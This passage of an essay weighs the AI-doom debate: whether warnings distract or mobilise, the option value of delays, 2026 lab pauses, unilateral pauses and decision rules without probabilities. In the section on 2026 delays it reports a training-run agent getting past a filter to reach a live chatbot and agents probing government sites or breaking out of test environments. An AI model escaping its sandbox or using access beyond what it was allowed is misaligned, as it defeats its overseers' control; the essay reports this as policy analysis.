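Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the most pessimistic people in the debate about superintelligence. Readers often ask whether they are pessimists by temperament. They answer in *Are you just pessimistic?* that they are keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war and extreme climate change. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They also think humanity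 can stop AI development and, with a lot more time, could learn to build superintelligence safely.

In Romer's terms they are conditional optimists, although their condition is a worldwide halt. Their message is therefore not itself fatalistic, but a reader who believes them about the danger and thinks governments will never agree to stop could still become a fatalist.

Soares and Yudkowsky say that neither temperament nor the number of hopeful or frightening stories people can tell should affect forecasts about superintelligence. Someone could fill a book with stories of how the world came to have exactly eight whales, all of them purple, but that outcome would still be unlikely because so many other things could happen to whales. They think a good future with superintelligence is similarly specific, and that current methods give people very little ability to steer towards it.

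Soares and Yudkowsky are right that counting stories is a poor way to forecast. Their comparison with whales is weaker, because nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, while thousands of people are trying to make AI do what humans want. The two sides disagree mostly about whether those people can succeed. Soares and Yudkowsky add that someone who could only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" would have ample reason to support an aggressive international response. The earlier arithmetic supports this for the ten-year halt, even at a cost of $100 trillion, if a halt would remove half of the risk.

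### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry more that talk of AI doom distracts from present harms than that it causes despair. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". After the warnings of September 2026, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk is a highly convenient way for executives to avoid the harms their products already cause. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and schools had begun to ban AI from classrooms.

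Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that academics with no company to promote are just as worried. This is a good answer to the suspicion that executives invented the danger as a distraction. But a sincere warning can also distract people, so somebody had to test whether these warnings do.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people in 2024. They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the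 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter.

As one would expect, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, which would fall if the headlines distracted people from those harms.

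| What people rated about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, inconclusive |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36, inconclusive | +0.07, inconclusive |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, inconclusive |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if none were true. After they adjusted for this, most of these effects became inconclusive. The fall of 0.42 is the only real hint of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold after the adjustment and didn't reappear in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

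This is strong evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. *Nature* and Lennard, however, were mainly worried about public debate as a whole. Newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited days, and an experiment that measures opinions minutes after someone reads five headlines can't show how editors or lawmakers allocate that space and time. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger usually helps the others. That seems likely when one measure addresses more than one danger, as an outside audit of AI companies might, but less likely when a government has a single team of AI specialists and has to choose what they work on.

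### Do warnings move people to act?

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, tested a much longer warning. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book, answered Kestin's counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

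The median answer rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

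If the talk had made people fatalistic, fewer of them would probably have called the problem a priority. This counts slightly against Pinker, but the audience had chosen to attend a lecture on a book with an alarming title, one of the researchers had written the book, and there was no control group. Agreeing with a statement on the way out is also much easier than acting on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found only a slight and inconclusive rise in concern after they read articles on AI safety.

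In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children had the most. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

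These results fit Pinker's view that warning of doom is a poor way to rally the public, though they suggest that the message leaves people indifferent more than it makes them despair. They also predate the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience. A warning from inside the companies may rally people where a campaigner's message fails, but the size of the post's audience doesn't show whether readers acted on it.

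A campaign about jobs and children could win more supporters and still do little about AI doom. If it led to a law protecting teenagers from harmful chatbots, that law might be well worth having, but it would leave r close to zero for a danger that arises inside a laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will create demand for broader regulation. People who want a halt to protect humanity would have to make sure that the broader rules followed, and they should be honest with their supporters about that goal.

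### When should a pessimist relent?

Frightening people for years does harm even if it works at first. Valentine, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has spent well over a decade among people who worry about AI and thinks the fear has harmed them. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares a house on fire, where everyone inside should be alarmed, with a house sinking into quicksand over several decades, where alarm will exhaust people long before they find a way out. He describes people who wonder whether it's ethical to have children or see no point in saving for retirement, and others who were frightened enough to excuse deceit and manipulation.

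In June 2025 he proposed a "collective stop loss order", named after an investor's instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price. If the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", he wants people to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He would like them to spend more effort describing a future they want. He suspects that some very intelligent people are expressing old emotional pain through their focus on doom, though he doesn't say that the danger is imaginary. He admits that this theory is hard to test. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show that AI is safe, because people can fear something for emotional reasons and still be right that it is dangerous.

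The first reply to his post was that 2028 is far too early. Most people the commenter knew who expected powerful AI soon thought it most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be weak evidence for them. How much someone should update depends on how much of the risk they expected before 2028. Suppose Ana has a p(doom) of 50 percent, with 5 of those 50 points falling before 2028. If 2028 comes and everyone is alive, her estimate should fall to 45 / 95, or about 47 percent. Ben also starts at 50 percent, but 40 of his points fall before 2028, so his estimate should fall to 10 / 60, or about 17 percent.

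As worded, Valentine's test would also require a pessimist to reconsider just when his forecast was coming true. January 2028 is about a year away, and the situation already feels very different from June 2025. Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that agents have broken out of test environments, the heads of leading AI companies have asked for a slowdown, and an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But Valentine also says that people should reconsider if they see more evidence of increasing direness than of actual doom, and a pessimist expects things to look steadily worse until the catastrophe happens.

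His idea of committing to a test in advance is still good, because people who are afraid can always find a reason to stay afraid. The test has to follow from what each person predicts. Someone who thinks AI systems will deceive their makers more as they become more capable could agree to lower her p(doom) if several new generations deceived them less, provided researchers had ways of catching deception that the systems couldn't evade. Someone who thinks AI will remain a controllable tool could say now how serious an escape would have to be to change his mind.

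## Which precautions are cheap and which can be undone

Caution about AI can mean more research, outside testing of new systems, a waiting period before companies use them, a pause in training or a worldwide halt. These measures differ in cost and in how easily people can reverse them if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A government can cut a research budget next year, but it may not be able to revive an industry that it shut down ten years ago.

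Outside testing is a small burden and is easy to stop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on OpenAI's premises. Development continues while they work, so a false alarm would waste little more than some staff time. But testing only protects people if someone can hold back a system that fails. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make outside testing compulsory and let the government block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but expects officials to face disputed judgment calls because nobody yet has a reliable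 way to measure how risky a model is.

### What people gain by waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why people should sometimes delay an irreversible choice even if going ahead looks worthwhile. A company that floods a valley to make a reservoir can't get the old valley back, but if it waits a year, it can still flood the valley then, when it may know more about what the valley is worth. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more.

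Suppose that building superintelligence yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it isn't, and that there is a 5 percent chance it isn't. Building it now is worth

(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45

Never building it is worth 0, so people who had to decide today should build. Now suppose they can wait a few years at a cost of 5, which has to cover everything they lose in the meantime, including the people who die before AI could have cured them. If waiting reveals whether the system is safe, they will build it only if it is, and waiting is worth

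(0.95 × 100) − 5 = 90

If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble as before and have paid 5 for the delay, so waiting is worth 40. Whether they should wait therefore depends on what they expect to learn. The same calculation gives these results for other probabilities:

| Chance that AI is unsafe | Build now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 94 | 84 |
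| 5% | 45 | 90 | 40 |
| 10% | −10 | 85 | −5 |
| 20% | −120 | 75 | −5 |

People who put p(doom) at 10 or 20 percent would decide not to build if they learned nothing while waiting, so their only loss would be from the delay itself. A person at 1 percent and a person at 20 percent disagree about whether to build today, but both should wait if waiting would reveal the truth. With these payoffs, waiting is then the best choice for anyone between half a percent and 95 percent. This is probably the best argument that people can agree on caution without agreeing on p(doom), but it only supports delays that teach people something.

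Few delays would show for certain whether a system is safe. For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, waiting is better than building now if it gives testers a better than one in ten chance of catching an unsafe system. That threshold is low, but tests can also reject safe systems. If testers caught half of the unsafe systems and wrongly rejected a quarter of the safe ones, waiting would be worth about 41, which is less than building at once.

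Waiting can also be worthwhile if engineers use the time to make the system safer, as they do in Bostrom's surgery model. Lowering the chance of disaster from 5 to 4 percent adds 11 to the value of building, which is more than the delay subtracts. If nobody can settle the basic disputes about AI in time, as Irving expects, most of the value of a delay would have to come from such safety improvements.

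### The delays of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to check its filters for gaps. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had found a gap and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, though it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. According to the company's account, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of those models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

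The delay was short, and OpenAI had said what it needed to check before resuming. But closing a gap in a filter is much easier than finding out whether a superintelligence would try to escape. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects to need more. If OpenAI fixes only the latest fault during each pause, it could pause many times without answering the larger question.

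Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, was longer but probably had less effect. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The rest of Anthropic's research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost the company much. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement.

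Amodei's other measure is a law he wants that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate how much time such waits would gain. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter measure that would bar companies from using more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable.

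| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
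| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power | Rapid self-improvement by AI | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods gain little time because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that the time gained falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The estimates are less independent than they look, since Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland also says his figures are highly uncertain. The estimates measure only time, which someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would count as a loss. If AI would have prevented every death, a 126-day delay would lose about 21 million lives, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to make up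 for them.

The cap gains the most time, and it might not cost companies much at first, because they could use the freed computing power to serve customers. But Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison seems fair if Anthropic never does more than hold back a model for 14 days. But Lifland also values the wait as practice. A company that has learned to hold back a model for two weeks will find it easier to hold one back for six months, so a small precaution can keep larger ones possible.

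### Could people undo a halt?

A halt preserves the choice to build AI only if people can later lift the halt. Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that they almost certainly could. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

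wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post, predicts the opposite. Progress in AI depends on enormous investment, and investors scare easily. Once the money stopped, it would be hard to get it flowing again, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving, which would make AI cheaper to build each year until someone tried again. This is a good reason to think that a halt could last longer and cost more than planned. It is a weaker reason to think that it would last forever.

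Some precautions have been relaxed quickly, and others have lasted for decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain genetic engineering experiments and for a conference the next year to reconsider it. The conference agreed that most of the experiments could resume under safety rules. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force fifty years later. A ban with no end date can easily stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

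OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, though less than some other measures, and warn that developers could manipulate the score. A milestone that nobody could reach would make the limits permanent, while one that was too easy would end them before people had learned much. A fixed end date would keep the limits from becoming permanent, but they could still end too early.

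Measures that make a pause harder to violate can also make it harder to end. Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a plan for a pause of at least ten years. A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday drafted the plan. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train more powerful models, and most existing chips of that kind would gradually be replaced with chips that run approved models well but have little practical use for training new ones, even if stolen. The group considers this feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause once they were confident that others were pausing too.

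People could keep using approved AI models during such a pause, so they would lose much less than if they gave up AI altogether. Controlling hardware might also require less surveillance than controlling what everyone does with a computer, although inspectors would still have to find the old chips. But to end the pause, people would have to start making training chips again, which could take years. That delay makes it harder for a government to cheat or abandon the pause too soon, but it also means people lose more if the alarm was false.

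In the worked case, someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 5 percent, and expects a delay to show whether the system is safe, should accept up to a 47 percent risk that the delay becomes a permanent ban. If the delay would catch an unsafe system only one time in five, the limit falls to 9 percent. If the risk is instead permanent surveillance of the world, and that would be half as bad as an AI disaster, the two limits are about 8 percent and 1 percent. So someone can agree with Grace about the danger and still oppose a halt, because they expect people to learn little from it or fear what governments would do to enforce it.

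### What if only the careful stop?

If the most careful company stops and its rivals don't, less careful people may build the first superintelligence, in which case stopping would have increased the danger. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Donald Trump makes a similar argument for the whole country. According to Condon, he told journalists in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot.

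In November 2026 this objection divided people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous. Scott Alexander had coined the term SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view that companies and countries that understand the danger should stop building advanced AI even if nobody else does, and that worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out Alexander's case against SURA before answering it. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead. They could then pause among themselves near the most dangerous point and use their lead to make one system safe. He thinks they won't be able to do this if they stop now or lose their most worried employees.

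An example with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of leading to doom if a careful company builds it first, and a 20 percent chance if a careless rival does. A worldwide pause would cut the risk to 2 percent. If the careful company stops for good, it will either set off a worldwide pause or leave the field to its rival. Stopping reduces the risk only if the chance of setting off the pause is above about 56 percent, and few people would be that confident.

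A person who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless might put the two risks at 90 and 95 percent instead. The careful company's lead then reduces the risk only slightly, and stopping makes sense if it has a little over a 5 percent chance of getting everyone else to stop too. So two people can agree that rivals may continue and still disagree about whether to stop, because they disagree about how much a careful company can reduce the risk.

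Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is unsure how hard alignment will be, accepts that a worldwide pause may never come, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He thinks extreme versions of SURA could backfire but expects reasonable ones to help even without a worldwide pause, since people who quit and raise the alarm get attention. Coxon's resignation did, and Amodei called for a slowdown within days, though he may have been planning to anyway. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's efforts to lead the industry make other companies race harder. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, the careful company shortens the time everyone has to work on safety, a drawback of staying in the race that the example leaves out.

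Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that every side in a race thinks it is the good one. He draws on Alexander's older essays, which praised logical debate because it favours people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Racing to build powerful AI first is like violence in this respect. If an American company may race because it trusts itself more than its rivals, a Chinese company may race for the same reason, and both will go as fast as they can. This is a strong objection to racing as a general rule, but it helps less when a company has already offered to stop and found that its rival won't.

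Alexander replied that a mutual pause had always been his first choice, and that when bargaining fails, the better side needn't surrender. He compared SURA to asking Ukraine to give up its war, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it had stopped the cartels, should reward or arrest the citizens.

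Alexander's comparisons fit better if the careful company's AI would be much safer than its rival's, and Pace's fit better if both AIs would probably be disastrous. Which comparisons fit also depends on which companies someone can influence. A government that can stop both should judge each by the danger it poses, but an employee who can influence only one has to consider what the other will do.

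Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea. A company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others didn't follow. If, in the example, the careful company lost some of its lead in a failed pause and the risk rose from 10 to 12 percent, the pause would be worth trying with a better than 20 percent chance of spreading, instead of 56. Rivals would also have less to gain by refusing, because they would know the company was going to resume training. Irving warns that such promises are hard to get, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies don't usually do.

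Lifland recommends much the same to the United States. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. He thinks slowing down at home could not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, which gave rivals hardly any time to follow or pull ahead, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond.

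## How to choose when nobody can defend a probability

Most of the calculations so far require a probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who expect AI to develop much as earlier technologies did, think nobody can supply one that governments should act on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that companies and individuals may find forecasts of AI doom useful, but object to using them to justify public policy, especially policies that restrict what people may build or publish.

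Good estimates of risk usually come from records or from theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid ruin the world's harvests, but they can calculate how often such an impact should occur from their records of thousands of small ones. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligence, or a theory of how people might lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

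Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster can defend a probability of AI doom by pointing to her success with other questions. An excellent record on elections would give nobody much reason to believe her if she announced that aliens would land within a year. She could also have a good record despite a habit of exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of scoring higher under a common scoring method.

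That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. One or two thousand would be enough if every question were about an event with a chance below 1 percent. People could therefore catch this kind of exaggeration if they looked for it. The more serious difficulty is that they still couldn't tell whether someone who was accurate about floods and bank failures would be accurate about superintelligence.

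Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government stops a small company from releasing a model because officials put the chance of disaster at 5 percent. The company can ask where the 5 percent came from, and "experienced forecasters feel it's about right" is a poor answer. But the company's neighbours could make a similar complaint if the government did nothing. They would be living with a risk because someone else believed the model was safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

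*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities because they let everyone see who has been right about AI's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of definite milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be useful. The two sides disagree about how much anyone can learn about extinction from success with such forecasts.

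### An unknown risk is not a small one

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander accepts this but asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. He also points out that they call restrictions on AI development likely to increase existential risk, even though they think nobody can estimate that risk.

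They could answer that people often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, locking a theatre's fire exits makes deaths more likely, whatever the chance of a fire. But in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that both the direction and the size of AI policies' consequences are uncertain. If so, they can't be very confident that restrictions would backfire.

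Lack of evidence doesn't make a low estimate any more reliable than a high one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the danger by counting the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why published estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. They deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think people who want restrictions have to prove their case. That rule is defensible in a debate about a law, but someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is needs to consider both sets of reasons.

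Requiring a policy to help in both cases would rule out some of the measures each side likes. The table gives Narayanan and Kapoor's view of three kinds of measure.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks | Helps | Helps |
| Releasing powerful models openly | Helps, by spreading power and encouraging competition | Could make it harder to control |
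| Limiting who can build powerful models | Harms, by concentrating the market | Might help to contain it |

They hope everyone can agree on measures like those in the top row. They also want governments to pursue open releases cautiously for now and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model, so a change of course would come too late for those already released. Allowing an open release is therefore a bet that the sceptics are right, and a ban is the opposite bet.

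In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan would demand a stronger justification for a restriction if it targets harm that hasn't happened yet, falls on people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, and criminally investigated a programmer, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. The restrictions later ended, and encryption now protects online banking and much else.

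Some people would rather make society harder to harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and experts could help hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software. Such measures help against any attacker, with or without AI, so they would be worth having even if AI posed no risk of doom. But these measures would probably do much less against a superintelligence that could find ways around them.

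People who disagree about p(doom) might still agree on a rule against letting AI systems improve themselves in a fully closed loop. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that AI development remains controllable as long as people are involved at enough points in the process. He thinks a fully closed loop could change this, and he calls it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He doesn't think the industry is close to an intelligence explosion. If he's right, the rule would burden developers little for now, and people who expect the loop soon would want the rule even more.

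### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy" is the argument that nobody has any idea what will happen, so everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire or the printing press, and that every specific story about AI's future is unlikely, including the one in which it kills everyone. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working society, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become gloomy. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports alignment research and has funded some.

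In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring. He then looks for a version of Cowen's argument that would work.

One could reason from the past that AI probably won't kill everyone, since none of humanity's many inventions has. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests the opposite. His history is questionable, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors, but he only needs it to show that people can choose a precedent to suit their conclusion.

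Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, but listing more outcomes doesn't make extinction less likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and thinking of another hundred reasons for their visit wouldn't make anyone safer. People also can't treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. According to Alexander, doctors said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, but nobody had yet done the studies.

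Alexander says that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a ball in a bag would give 50 percent each to "it is red", "it is blue" and "it is green", which adds up to 150 percent. Total ignorance therefore doesn't support 50 percent any more than it supports zero. Alexander's own estimate of 33 percent for extinction doesn't depend on the rule, because it comes from thinking about AI.

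Alexander leaves out what is probably Cowen's best argument. Cowen thinks the stable period that most living Americans have known is ending whatever they do about AI, so he compares two uncertain futures and writes that there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He expects AI to bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and he'd rather America led its development than China. He avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy because he gives reasons for thinking that holding back would be worse. But those reasons are forecasts about technology and international politics, and someone who believed that nobody can predict such things would have no more right to them than to a prediction of doom.

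Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is a more cautious sceptic. He doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but he knows of no conclusive argument against it and thinks the lack of one should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Around 1950, statisticians and economists devised several rules for choosing without probabilities. A person using them lists the possible states of the world and how well each option would turn out in each one. Suppose AI could be safe by default, safe only if people develop it carefully, or unsafe no matter how careful they are. People can race ahead, pace themselves, or halt. The payoffs below are invented, with −1,000 standing for AI doom.

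| | Safe by default | Safe only with care | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Pace** | 90 | 80 | −1,000 |
| **Halt** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Racing and pacing could both end in −1,000, while halting can't do worse than 10, so a person using maximin would halt. Maximin is close to Jonas's rule that nobody may stake the existence of humanity.

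Maximin can require absurd caution. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the better job she would have to fly, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she has to take the dull job. In the AI example, people would have to halt even if the chance that AI is unsafe were one in a trillion, or if the benefits of safe AI were a million times larger.

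Minimax regret avoids some of this by counting missed benefits as well as disasters. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. If AI is safe only with care, pacing has a payoff of 80 and racing has a payoff of −1,000, so the regret of racing is 1,080. A person using this rule chooses the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

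| Regret | Safe by default | Safe only with care | Unsafe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 0 | 1,080 | 1,010 | 1,080 |
| **Pace** | 10 | 0 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| **Halt** | 90 | 70 | 0 | 90 |

Halting is again the choice, by a wide margin. This matches the asymmetry argument, because people who halt needlessly lose at most 90, while people who wrongly go ahead lose more than 1,000.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that leaves room for optimism. A person chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each option's best outcome and gives the rest to its worst. The weight, written α, is literally an index of optimism. Someone with an α of 0 is using maximin, and someone with an α of 1 looks only at the best that could happen. Racing is better than halting if

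α × 100 − (1 − α) × 1,000 > 10

which requires an α above about 0.92. A person would therefore have to be very optimistic to race.

An ordinary expected value calculation gives the same figure. Someone comparing only racing and halting should race if she thinks AI is more than about 92 percent likely to be safe by default. So α works much like a probability here, except that nobody has to give evidence for it. Someone who defends an α of 0.95 by saying that new technologies usually turn out well is really defending a forecast.

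The Hurwicz rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. Pacing has the same worst outcome as racing and a slightly lower best one, so nobody using the rule would ever pace. Yet pacing gives up only 10 points if AI is safe by default, and it avoids doom if AI needs care. Most people would think that well worth it, so the rule seems badly suited to this choice.

### What if humanity needs AI?

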